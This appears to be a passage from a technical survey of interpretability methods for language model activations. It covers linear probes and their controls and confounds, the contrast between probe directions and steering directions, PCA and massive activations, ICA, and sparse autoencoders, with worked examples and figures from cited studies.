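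Probe scores can be near perfect at every layer whether or not intervening on the activations has a selective effect. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports probes that scored at least 0.999 at every layer in two models that handle both images and text. Intervening along a single direction worked in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL's path for understanding images, even an intervention on 16 dimensions had no selective effect.

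The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual practice of using probe rankings to shortlist layers and heads for causal tests. This is a reasonable use of a method that takes little compute, provided the shortlist also includes layers below the peak. A layer-by-layer profile also doesn't show how the network arrives at the concept. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) approaches this question by tracing a probe's score back to the earlier features that produce it.

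### Labels that carry no information

A probe can fit its training data perfectly even if the labels are coin flips. Suppose n activations lie in d dimensions in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label them with two classes, a linear probe with an offset can fit exactly

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n − 1. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) states this theorem, due to Thomas Cover, for probes without an offset; an offset acts as one extra dimension. If n is at most d + 1, the sum includes every term of the binomial expansion and equals 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the probe can fit every labelling.

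For Pythia-70m, with its 512 dimensions, the numbers are as follows.

| Training sentences | Share of labellings a probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 513 | all |
| 900 | more than 99.99% |
| 1,026 | exactly half |
| 1,200 | about one in four million |

Training reaches these fits in practice. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) notes that gradient descent on the logistic loss memorises the labels whenever the classes are linearly separable. A penalty on the weights may prevent a perfect fit, but high training accuracy still doesn't show that the probe has found a feature. Many studies use fewer examples than the activations have dimensions. Sadeghi and Becker, for instance, estimated their sentiment directions from 1,000 reviews, in models whose activations have several thousand dimensions. Real activations can violate general position, most simply when two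 identical inputs have different labels, but researchers can't rely on this to prevent a perfect fit.

Testing a probe on new sentences reveals this kind of memorisation, because the probe can't predict random labels better than chance on sentences it hasn't seen. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), three-class probes scored between 0.69 and 0.91 on 13 models, and shuffling the labels lowered the average to 0.332, almost exactly chance.

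Shuffling labels example by example misses another kind of memorisation, which testing on new sentences also fails to detect. If "cat" is a noun throughout the training data, a probe can learn to recognise "cat" and label it correctly in new sentences without reading anything about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Context is useless for this control task, so a probe can succeed only by identifying words and memorising their tags. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

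On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its 0.1-point advantage on the real task could come entirely from its greater capacity to memorise. Restricting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

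The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there, so the layer with the highest probe accuracy can be the one where memorising is easiest.

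A good control task depends on what the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success from states at different points in a model's written reasoning. Success rates vary with position, so one control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn how often each position succeeds but nothing about individual states. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, tests its probes only on words that never appeared in training, so memorising words doesn't help.

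### Confounds and new kinds of text

Control tasks don't help if the real labels correlate with another property of the inputs. Bau Lab gives the example of a probe for mentions of France, which may detect Paris instead because the two usually appear together in its training texts.

In the three-feature model, let f1 be the direction for France and f2 the direction for Paris. If the features are independent, the mean difference for France is exactly f1, because the other features contribute equally to both averages. But suppose Paris appears in half of the inputs with France and in 5% of those without. The mean difference becomes f1 + 0.45·f2, which points 27 degrees away from f1. More data with the same correlation would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this tilt.

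Comparing a probe with a classifier that has no access to the activations helps show how much the activations add. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to predict which of two conflicting instructions a model would obey. The system prompt, the text in which a developer instructs the model, asked for one thing, such as a reply in JSON, and the user asked for the opposite. A probe on the activation of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.97. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the style of the two instructions and which side gave which instruction scored 0.80. The activations therefore added 17 percentage points, although the probe scored 47 points above chance.

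Another baseline is a probe on a different model. *Excess Separability* requires the strongest classifier that surface differences allow, and *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) comes close to this by probing a small language model on the prompts. The paper's main probe predicted which prompts derail a 70-billion-parameter model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had never produced the responses in question, reached 0.72. Much of the signal was evidently in the prompts. The larger model may also represent the prompts in more detail, so even the remaining gap in accuracy may not reflect information about its own behaviour.

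Weaker controls can miss confounds. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares random directions with its probes for telling tests from real use. The random directions stay near an AUROC of 0.5 at every layer of six models. This shows that not just any direction separates the two sets of prompts, but a direction that tracked a confound, such as the prompts' topic or style, would also pass this control.

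Kirin's study shows how several confounds can affect one result. Its probe predicts whether a small model will solve a logic question. An early version read the text up to the line with the final answer, but in one set, 56% of the answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line. A stricter version read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and only from answers that had not yet reached a conclusion. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. The probe might still have been detecting hard questions. On 1,164 new questions, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the activations did.

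Kirin therefore compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, to hold difficulty constant. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs. This is good evidence that the probe detects more than difficulty, though the sample is small. A language model trained to read only the visible text did about as well, so the activations may contain little that the text does not.

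A probe that passes all these checks may still fail on different inputs. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on one category of instruction conflict and tested them on others. Average balanced accuracy fell from 0.68 within a category to 0.50, which is chance. Probes also fell close to chance when moved between the end of the system instruction and other token positions, even though probes trained at each position did well there. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies long inputs and multi-turn conversations as difficult shifts for probes meant to monitor deployed models. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) warns that deception probes with strong results on familiar data may not perform consistently elsewhere.

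### From the mean difference to the Fisher discriminant

A linear probe can read the same concept along several directions, which may differ greatly. The simplest is the difference between the two classes' mean activations, written Δ. It ignores how much activations vary within each class, so if they vary a lot along Δ for unrelated reasons, the two classes' scores overlap.

The Fisher discriminant takes this variation into account. Let S be the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how the coordinates vary and vary together among examples with the same label. For a direction w, the means of the two classes are w·Δ apart, and the variance of the scores within a class is w·Sw. The discriminant maximises

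(w·Δ)² / (w·Sw)

Setting the gradient to zero shows that Sw must be a multiple of Δ. Since only the direction matters,

w = S⁻¹Δ

If there are fewer examples than dimensions, S has no inverse. Adding λ|w|² to the denominator solves this problem and gives a whole family of directions:

w(λ) = (S + λI)⁻¹Δ

Here I is the identity matrix. Along an axis with within-class variance e, the formula divides the mean difference by e + λ. A very large λ divides all axes by nearly the same number, so w points in nearly the same direction as Δ. A small λ gives less weight to axes with high within-class variance. As λ approaches zero, the direction of w approaches the Fisher discriminant if S has an inverse. Otherwise, it approaches the direction of the part of Δ that lies along axes with no within-class variance in the training data.

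A small example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose a concept adds 2 to each of two coordinates, so Δ = (2, 2). Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 25.

| λ | Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (25, 1) | 0.93 |
| 13 (average variance) | (2.7, 1) | 0.82 |
| very large (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0.71 |

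The best probe gives almost no weight to the second coordinate because that coordinate is noisy, even though the concept changes both coordinates by the same amount. A probe's weights therefore describe how to read a concept from an activation, not how the activation changes when the concept is present.

The covariance connects the two. If π is the share of examples with the concept, the covariance of all the activations together is S + π(1 − π)ΔΔᵀ. Multiplying the discriminant S⁻¹Δ by this matrix gives

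Δ + π(1 − π)(Δ·S⁻¹Δ)Δ

which is a multiple of Δ. In the example, multiplying (25, 1) by S alone already gives (25, 25), which has the direction of the mean difference. Statisticians call the probe's weights a filter and the direction along which the classes differ a pattern.

A logistic regression probe usually resembles the filter. With normal distributions, equal covariances and unlimited data, it points in the same direction as the Fisher discriminant. With few examples and a weak penalty, it tends towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes. For the instruction conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the mean difference and a very lightly regularised discriminant were almost at right angles, with an average absolute cosine of 0.022. The best balanced accuracy was 0.81 for the mean difference and 0.97 for the discriminant. Logistic regression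 reached 0.92, and its average cosine with the discriminant was only 0.30.

### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Interventions, which either add a direction or remove one, can test whether the network uses a readable concept. If a concept affects later layers through the way it normally changes an activation, adding the pattern should change behaviour more than adding the filter. Sadeghi and Becker tested this across the whole family of directions, for truthfulness and sentiment, in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

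A harder push has a larger effect along almost any direction, so before comparing directions, they adjusted the strength of each push to give the same side effect. They measured this side effect as the change in the models' next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. The steering effect was the shift in preference from the best false answer to the true one for truthfulness, and from negative to positive words after a review for sentiment.

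In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best with λ near the average within-class variance, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance was at or near the best probe but had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The contrast was sharpest in Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness was barely useful as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.60, but still steered the model.

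They repeated the comparison at ten layers of each of the three models, for both concepts, which gave 60 cases. In 59 of them, the range of best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the range of best probes did, and in 55 of those the two ranges did not overlap. The exception was an early layer of Llama where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness at all. The 60 cases are far from independent, because they come from only three models and two concepts.

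For truthfulness, no direction in the family clearly steered better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, but intermediate directions had 27% to 56% more effect. Much of this advantage came from using different texts for probing and steering. With the same texts for both, it disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen.

A simple calculation explains most of the steering results by assuming that behaviour responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. Directions near the best probe had a cosine of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the limit on side effects allowed pushes along them to be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The calculation predicted where the best steering directions lay in all six cases.

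Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap between separating outcomes and steering them on four instruction conflicts in Llama 3.1 8B. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its coherent responses. The discriminant separated the outcomes best at the chosen layer, but adding it raised compliance only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. They also trained a separate logistic probe for each conflict, and adding the average of the four directions raised compliance to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, the average reached 39.5% and the individual probes reached 11% to 26%. Averaging may preserve what the four conflicts share by cancelling what is specific to each.

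This supports the finding that the direction that works best for reading an activation can work poorly for steering the model, but the study reports no steering results for the mean difference. The evidence covers one model and four conflicts, mostly about format and wording.

Even steering with the mean difference may fail. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a 3-million-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by searching and backtracking. Linear probes predicted whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the search. The researchers then steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently improved the model's reasoning. Correctness may depend on many separate steps, in which case a probe can read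 it from their results even though no single direction controls them.

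## What PCA shows about the directions of greatest variance

A linear probe can find only concepts the researcher thought of beforehand. PCA needs no labels, so it can reveal others, but the researcher then has to work out what, if anything, its directions mean.

### From activations to components

Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, define the first principal component as the direction of length 1 that captures the most variance. Each later component captures the most remaining variance among the directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Despite the name, principal components are directions in activation space, not parts of the network. The calculation has six steps:

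1. Collect n activations h, usually from one layer, and compute their mean μ.
2. Subtract μ from every activation.
3. Form the covariance matrix C, which is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ.
4. Find the eigenvectors of C, the vectors v of length 1 for which Cv = λv, and order them from the largest λ to the smallest.
5. Divide each λ by the sum of all of them to get that component's explained variance.
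6. Compute each activation's score on each component, v·(h − μ).

PCA uses the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix C because the variance along any unit vector u is u·Cu, which is largest when u is the first eigenvector. No other k directions reconstruct the centred activations with less squared error than the first k components, by a theorem of Eckart and Young cited in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014). The sign of a component is arbitrary, since v and −v explain the same variance.

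In the three-feature model, suppose f1 is active with probability 0.3 and f2 and f3 with probability 0.1 each. A feature with strength 1 and probability p has variance p(1 − p), and independent features simply add up:

C = 0.21·f1f1ᵀ + 0.09·f2f2ᵀ + 0.09·f3f3ᵀ

This gives a variance of 0.255 along the horizontal axis and 0.135 along the vertical axis, with no covariance between them. The first component is therefore (1, 0), which is f1, and explains 65% of the variance. The second is (0, 1). The mean activation is (0.2, 0), so the scores are as follows.

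| Active features | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.2 | 0 |
| f1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| f2 | −0.7 | 0.87 |
| f3 | −0.7 | −0.87 |
| f2 and f3 | −1.2 | 0 |

The second component is a contrast between f2 and f3. It matches neither feature, and its score is zero both when they are both active and when they are both absent.

### Why variance is not meaning

Even the first component matches f1 only because f2 and f3 are equally common. If the probability of f2 rises to 0.2, the first component turns 18 degrees away from f1.

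If all three features have the same probability p, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix:

C = 1.5·p(1 − p)·I

The variance is now the same in every direction, so every direction is an eigenvector and PCA has no preferred axes. Software will still return two components, but their directions depend on chance fluctuations in the sample, and a new sample will give different ones.

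PCA fails here because it uses only the mean and covariance of the activations. Dyer and Kording illustrate this with a single cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds and a line drawing of a dinosaur, all of which have the same principal components.

PCA also requires its components to be at right angles to one another, which features need not be. No two features in the model are at right angles, so PCA can match at most one of them. PCA also can't return more directions than there are dimensions. Sharkey and colleagues give this limit as a key reason why researchers who expect superposition have turned to other methods.

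PCA also tends to rank rare features low, because they contribute little variance. A feature with strength a that is active with probability p contributes a²p(1 − p) to the variance along its direction. At equal strength, a feature that is active on half of all tokens contributes 250 times as much variance as one that is active on one token in a thousand. The rare feature would need to be about 16 times as strong to contribute the same amount. Rare features are also the ones that a network can most easily store in superposition.

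*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split up the activation from which a language model predicts the answer in indirect-object identification. All the autoencoder's features together explained 99.7% of the variance. The 15 that responded selectively to names explained 30.7%, and the most selective one explained only 3.4%. A researcher who kept only the directions with the most variance could easily discard a feature that explains so little. This may partly explain why, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports, PCA did worse than most baselines at detecting and steering concepts in recent benchmarks.

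### Separating classes and counting dimensions

PCA is useful for a first look at a dataset. A common check is to plot each activation's scores on the first two principal components, then colour the points by class. If the classes form separate groups, the concept that distinguishes them is probably one of the main sources of variation in the dataset. PCA can't memorise the labels as a probe can, because it doesn't use them. However, a confound can still produce the groups, for example if all the sentences in one class are longer.

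Overlap between classes in a PCA plot is little evidence that the model doesn't represent the difference between them. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, gave 85 coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined statements to Gemma 3 4B. Plots of the first two components at four depths showed no stable separation into four groups. Yet a linear probe at layer 18 distinguished coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 on families of statements it had not seen in training. The first two components at that layer explained 74.4% of the variance, so a plot can show most of the variance and still miss a distinction that a probe can detect.

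Researchers also use PCA to estimate how many dimensions a dataset occupies, by counting the components needed to explain a chosen share of the variance. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies PCA to 377 to 463 vectors per model, which represent different roles the model can play. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among roles. On ordinary chat responses, the components of this space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance, so the low count describes differences between roles, not activations in general.

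The number of components needed depends heavily on the chosen share of variance. For the prompts in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of human judgements about harm, 42 components explained 64% of the variance in Qwen3-4B's activations, and 119 explained 95%. The number also depends on the sample size, because n centred activations span at most n − 1 dimensions. PCA on Lee's 85 statements could find at most 84 dimensions, although the model's residual stream has 2,560. PCA also counts dimensions rather than features, so it will never find more than two in the three-feature model.

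### PCA on differences between paired prompts

Researchers can also use PCA to search for a chosen concept by applying it to differences between activations. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars", and subtract one activation from the other in each pair. This cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. If the concept adds roughly the same vector every time, the differences all point in roughly the same direction, and the first component should recover that direction.

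The usual centring step would ruin this. If D is the difference for one pair and Δ is the average difference, then

average of DDᵀ = covariance of D + ΔΔᵀ

Ordinary PCA first subtracts Δ, the average difference within the pairs, so it keeps only the covariance, which describes how the pairs' differences vary around that average. Centring removes the ΔΔᵀ term, which contains most of the information about the concept. To keep that information, researchers can skip the centring, or they can reverse the order of subtraction in a random half of the pairs, which brings the average close to zero.

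In the three-feature model, suppose f1 is active in the first prompt of every pair and inactive in the second, while f2 and f3 are each active independently with probability 0.1 in each prompt.

| Treatment of the differences | Horizontal | Vertical | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not centred | 1.09 | 0.27 | f1 |
| Centred | 0.09 | 0.27 | at right angles to f1 |

With centring, PCA returns the contrast between f2 and f3, which is unrelated to the concept the pairs were meant to isolate.

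When the differences are consistent, the first component is nearly the same as the mean difference from the previous section. PCA also gives the explained variance, which indicates whether one direction is enough. In the example, f1 accounts for 80% of the uncentred total. If the first component accounted for only 30%, the concept might occupy several dimensions, or the pairs might be badly matched. Unlike ordinary PCA, this method depends on labels, because the researcher has to know what distinguishes the prompts in each pair. It is also open to the same confounds as a probe.

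### Massive activations

In many language models, the first principal component of the residual stream mostly reflects a few tokens with extremely large activations, called massive activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that early MLP layers write these activations into a few coordinates to create attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention largely regardless of their content.

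A simple example shows how so few tokens can dominate the first component. Suppose the variance of ordinary activations, summed over all directions, is 1, and one token in 200 is displaced by 100 along a fixed direction. By the formula for rare features, the displaced tokens add 100² × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 50, to the variance along that direction. The first component then explains about 98% of the total variance, although 99.5% of the tokens hardly differ along it.

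Delisle and Tan measured the first component's share of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. It ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, and was 97% in GPT-2. The share can change greatly with depth. In Pythia-1.4B it was 93% to 94% at layers 3 and 12 but 11% at the last layer. The main change at the last layer could be that the outliers have gone, but a researcher who compared explained variance across those layers might conclude that the model's representation suddenly becomes richer.

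The simplest remedy is to drop the first token of each text, where massive activations often occur. This lowered the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share was still 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Another option is to remove activations with a large norm, or length, whatever their position. Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm on activations from Qwen models. Each cutoff removed about 0.8% of activations at the early and middle layers they tested, so the outliers seem to form a distinct group, and the exact cutoff matters little.

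Dropping outliers isn't always enough, because ordinary differences in norm can also dominate the first component. Lee used only the last token of each prompt, which excluded the first token. Even so, the first component at layer 12 explained 92.2% of the variance, and its scores correlated at 0.99995 with the activations' norms. After Lee rescaled every activation to length 1, the first component explained 26.1%. Checking this correlation takes one line of code and should come before interpreting a first component.

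Rescaling discards any information in the norm, such as how strongly a lone feature is active. Another option is to remove only the first component and analyse the rest. Delisle and Tan did this before training sparse autoencoders, but added the component back before returning activations to the language model because the model relies on it for attention sinks.

### Waves from smooth data

PCA can also produce regular patterns that are easy to overinterpret. When data change smoothly over time or space, the principal components tend to look like waves, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn published this result in 2023 under the name "phantom oscillations", and Dyer and Kording discuss it. These patterns can mislead anyone who runs PCA on activations from an ordered series, such as numbers, dates or successive positions in a text.

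In plots of the leading principal components of language model activations, the months of the year form a circle and historical years form a rippled curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) traces both shapes to how often words appear near each other in text. For two months, this depends mainly on the number of months between them. The researchers prove that, if this holds exactly, the principal components of simple word vectors are sine and cosine waves over the year. The first two have the same frequency, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. Years don't wrap around, so their curve is open, and the higher-frequency waves add the ripples. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of large language models.

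These waves reflect a real order in the data, and linear probes can recover the year from them. But the same dependence on distance generates all the waves, so they don't each represent a separate concept.

According to *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), phantom oscillations can be recognised because each component has its own frequency and the lower frequencies explain more variance. The paper finds that, in a network trained on nuclear physics data, the first two components of the network's vectors for proton number separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness alone is unlikely to cause this separation, since it puts neighbouring numbers far apart.

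### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses both the covariance of the activations and the shape of their distribution along each direction. It first centres the activations and whitens them, which means dividing each principal component's score by its standard deviation. After whitening, the variance is 1 in every direction, so it no longer distinguishes one axis from another. ICA then rotates the axes until the scores along them are as far as possible from a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

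Gaussian distributions are avoided because mixtures of many independent quantities tend towards them. Scores along a direction that corresponds to a single sparse feature are usually near one value and occasionally far from it. Excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardised scores minus 3, is one measure of this. It is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and about 15 for a feature that is active 5% of the time.

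Suppose we remove f3 from the three-feature model, leaving f1 and f2, each active with probability p = 0.05. PCA returns the directions f1 − f2 and f1 + f2, neither of which is a feature. Whitening stretches the plane until f1 and f2, originally 120 degrees apart, are at right angles. The excess kurtosis is then about 15 along each feature and 7.5 halfway between them, so ICA recovers both features.

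With f3 back in the model, ICA fails too. The variance is already equal in all directions, so whitening only rescales the plane. The excess kurtosis is also the same in every direction, at 7.5, so it can't be used to choose a rotation. With another measure of non-Gaussianity, ICA might find a best rotation, but its two axes would still be at right angles, so at most one could match a feature.

Real activations also cause practical difficulties, which Liu and Han (2026) tried to solve in *ICA Lens*. They collected a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. On raw activations, the standard algorithm reached a stable answer in only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Rescaling every activation to length 1 raised this to 8, and accepting a layer once 95% of its components were stable raised it to 10. For the remaining layers, they reduced the number of components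 until the fit succeeded.

They then drew 150 ICA components at random, and expert annotators labeled 127 of them with high confidence. The labels included the word "after", video-game language and Turkish text. A second expert tested these labels on newly written sentences and found 121 supported and six partly supported. This is good evidence that people can interpret ICA components, but it doesn't show an advantage over PCA, because the audit covered only ICA.

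For that comparison, Liu and Han used SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In its sparse-probing test, a probe may use only the few components or latents whose average activations differ most between two classes of text. ICA was consistently more accurate than PCA in all three models and competitive with publicly released sparse autoencoders. ICA and PCA both describe the same space, using no more directions than it has dimensions, so ICA's higher accuracy supports choosing directions by non-Gaussianity rather than variance.

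A second test, targeted probe perturbation, ablates the components most associated with one class and checks whether probes for the other classes are unaffected. ICA did better than the sparse autoencoders when the test removed a small or medium number of components, but the autoencoders matched or beat it at larger numbers. This result deserves less weight because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the test fails several reliability checks at its standard settings and recommends against using it to evaluate sparse autoencoders. The most reliable test in Chanin's study was a version of sparse probing with 113 tasks, whereas Liu and Han used SAEBench's eight default datasets.

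Searching for non-Gaussian components may also bias the results towards narrow detectors over broad themes. In all three models, the components with the highest kurtosis tended to respond to single tokens or short phrases, while those that depended on wider context had lower kurtosis.

Like PCA, ICA returns at most 768 components for GPT-2 Small and 2,304 for Gemma 2 2B. If a layer stores more features than that, ICA can't give each one its own component.

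## What sparse autoencoders show about the features in an activation

A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and represents each activation with only a few of them. Unlike PCA and ICA, it can return more directions than an activation has dimensions.

### Encoder, code and decoder

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, whose units are the latents. Researchers train it on activations from one place in a language model, whose own weights stay fixed. For an activation h, the encoder computes a code z with one number per latent, and the decoder turns the code back into an estimate of h:

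z = σ(W·h + b)

ĥ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + … + zm·dm + c

Each row of W is the direction one latent reads, and d1, d2 and so on are the directions the latents write. The offsets b and c are learned too. The function σ makes most of the numbers in the code zero and none of them negative. A latent's reading direction is a filter and its writing direction is a pattern, as defined in the section on probes, and the two may differ.

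Training minimises

average of |h − ĥ|² + λ·(sparsity penalty)

Sparsity favours the true features, which reconstruction alone wouldn't single out. In the three-feature model, four latents that write (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every activation exactly, but they need two active latents each for f2 and f3. Latents that write f1, f2 and f3 need only one active latent when a single feature is active, as is usual when features are rare.

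Suppose the latents also read along f1, f2 and f3, with no offsets, and σ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Active features | Before the ReLU | Code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | (1, −1/2, −1/2) | (1, 0, 0) | exact |
| f2 | (−1/2, 1, −1/2) | (0, 1, 0) | exact |
| f1 and f2 | (1/2, 1/2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | half the activation |
| f2 and f3 | (−1, 1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1/2, 1/2) | half the activation |
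| all three | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | exact, but the code misses all three |

When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and each feature has its own latent, which no choice of axes could achieve. When two features are active, their latents respond at half strength because each feature's overlap with the other subtracts 1/2. Only 0.7% of inputs have two active features at p = 0.05, so the reconstruction still explains almost 99% of the variance.

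Changing the encoder weights can't fix the half-strength codes without causing errors elsewhere. The first latent would need to be 1 for f1 by itself, f1 with f2, and f1 with f3. Its reading direction would then have to respond only to f1, and no direction in this model does. A slower procedure that searched for the best code for each activation would find (1, 1, 0) for f1 with f2. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the loss from computing the code in one step the "amortisation gap".

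### Rules for keeping the code sparse

Four rules are common.

| Rule | Latents that stay active | How the researcher sets the sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | All with a positive value | Penalty λ·(z1 + z2 + … + zm) |
| TopK | The k largest for each activation | Choice of k |
| BatchTopK | The k·B largest in a batch of B activations | Choice of k as an average |
| JumpReLU | Those above a learned threshold | Penalty λ·(number of active latents) |

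The L1 penalty makes every active latent too weak, an effect called shrinkage. If one feature is active with strength 1 and its latent has exactly the right decoder direction, training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value. The minimum is at z = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.2, z is 0.9 instead of 1. The penalty also requires decoder directions of fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce it by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to compensate.

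TopK has no such penalty, but it allows the same number of latents for every token, however simple or complex. BatchTopK lets the number vary between tokens. After training, it uses a fixed threshold so a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in the batch.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ:

z = a if a > θ, and 0 otherwise

where a is the value before the rule applies. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used this rule for a public suite of autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. Because a small change in θ usually leaves the number of active latents unchanged, the exact gradient is useless for learning the threshold, and they trained it with an approximate one. *Jumping Ahead* (2024) adds a practical detail: training the logarithm of θ keeps the threshold positive.

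An example from *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows why a threshold helps. When a feature is present, its latent's value before the activation function is normally distributed around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the feature is absent, interference produces values around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. With a plain ReLU, the latent would activate on half of the inputs without the feature. An offset of −1 lowers that share to 16%, but it also lowers the typical value for a real feature from 2 to 1. A threshold of 1 gives the same 16% and leaves the typical value at about 2.

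The activation function a sparse autoencoder needs also depends on the sign of the overlaps between features. In the three-feature model all overlaps are negative, so a ReLU is enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that, when features are very sparse, TopK and JumpReLU can also recover features with positive overlaps, because they can discard small positive values.

### From a numbered latent to a named feature

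Training a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of numbered latents. A researcher looking for a known concept can rank the latents by how much their average activation differs between texts with and without that concept, as in the sparse-probing test of ICA. A linear probe on the top k latents, called a k-sparse probe, then measures how well they predict the concept. With k = 1, it tests whether a single latent can predict the concept on its own.

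Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran this test on BatchTopK autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using tasks such as sentiment, language and profession. Average accuracy was 0.72 with the best single latent and 0.85 with the best five, so one latent is not enough for many of these concepts. Sparse probes can also be confounded in the same ways as ordinary probes.

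Without a concept in mind, researchers usually read the texts that activate a latent most strongly and look for what they share. Since there are far too many latents for people to do this by hand, a language model often writes the descriptions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used the following procedure:

1. Collect 40 short texts that activate the latent, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, and highlight the active tokens.
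2. Ask a language model to describe what they have in common.
3. Give a model the description with 50 activating and 50 non-activating texts.
4. Measure how often it correctly judges which texts activate the latent (detection) and whether highlighted tokens are the active ones (fuzzing).

Taking texts from every band of activation strength matters because the strongest activations alone can make a feature look simpler than it is. For autoencoders on MLP outputs in Gemma 2 2B, the descriptions averaged 76% accuracy on detection and 81% on fuzzing, where guessing would give 50%. They were less accurate for weaker activations.

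A good score shows that the description predicts when the latent is active, but not how the latent affects the model's output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) looks for that effect in the weights. It compares each latent's decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gives a list of the tokens that the latent promotes. About a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 2B and 9B promoted a coherent group, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust". That share depends on the study's cutoffs, and latents that fail the test may have other roles, such as directing attention.

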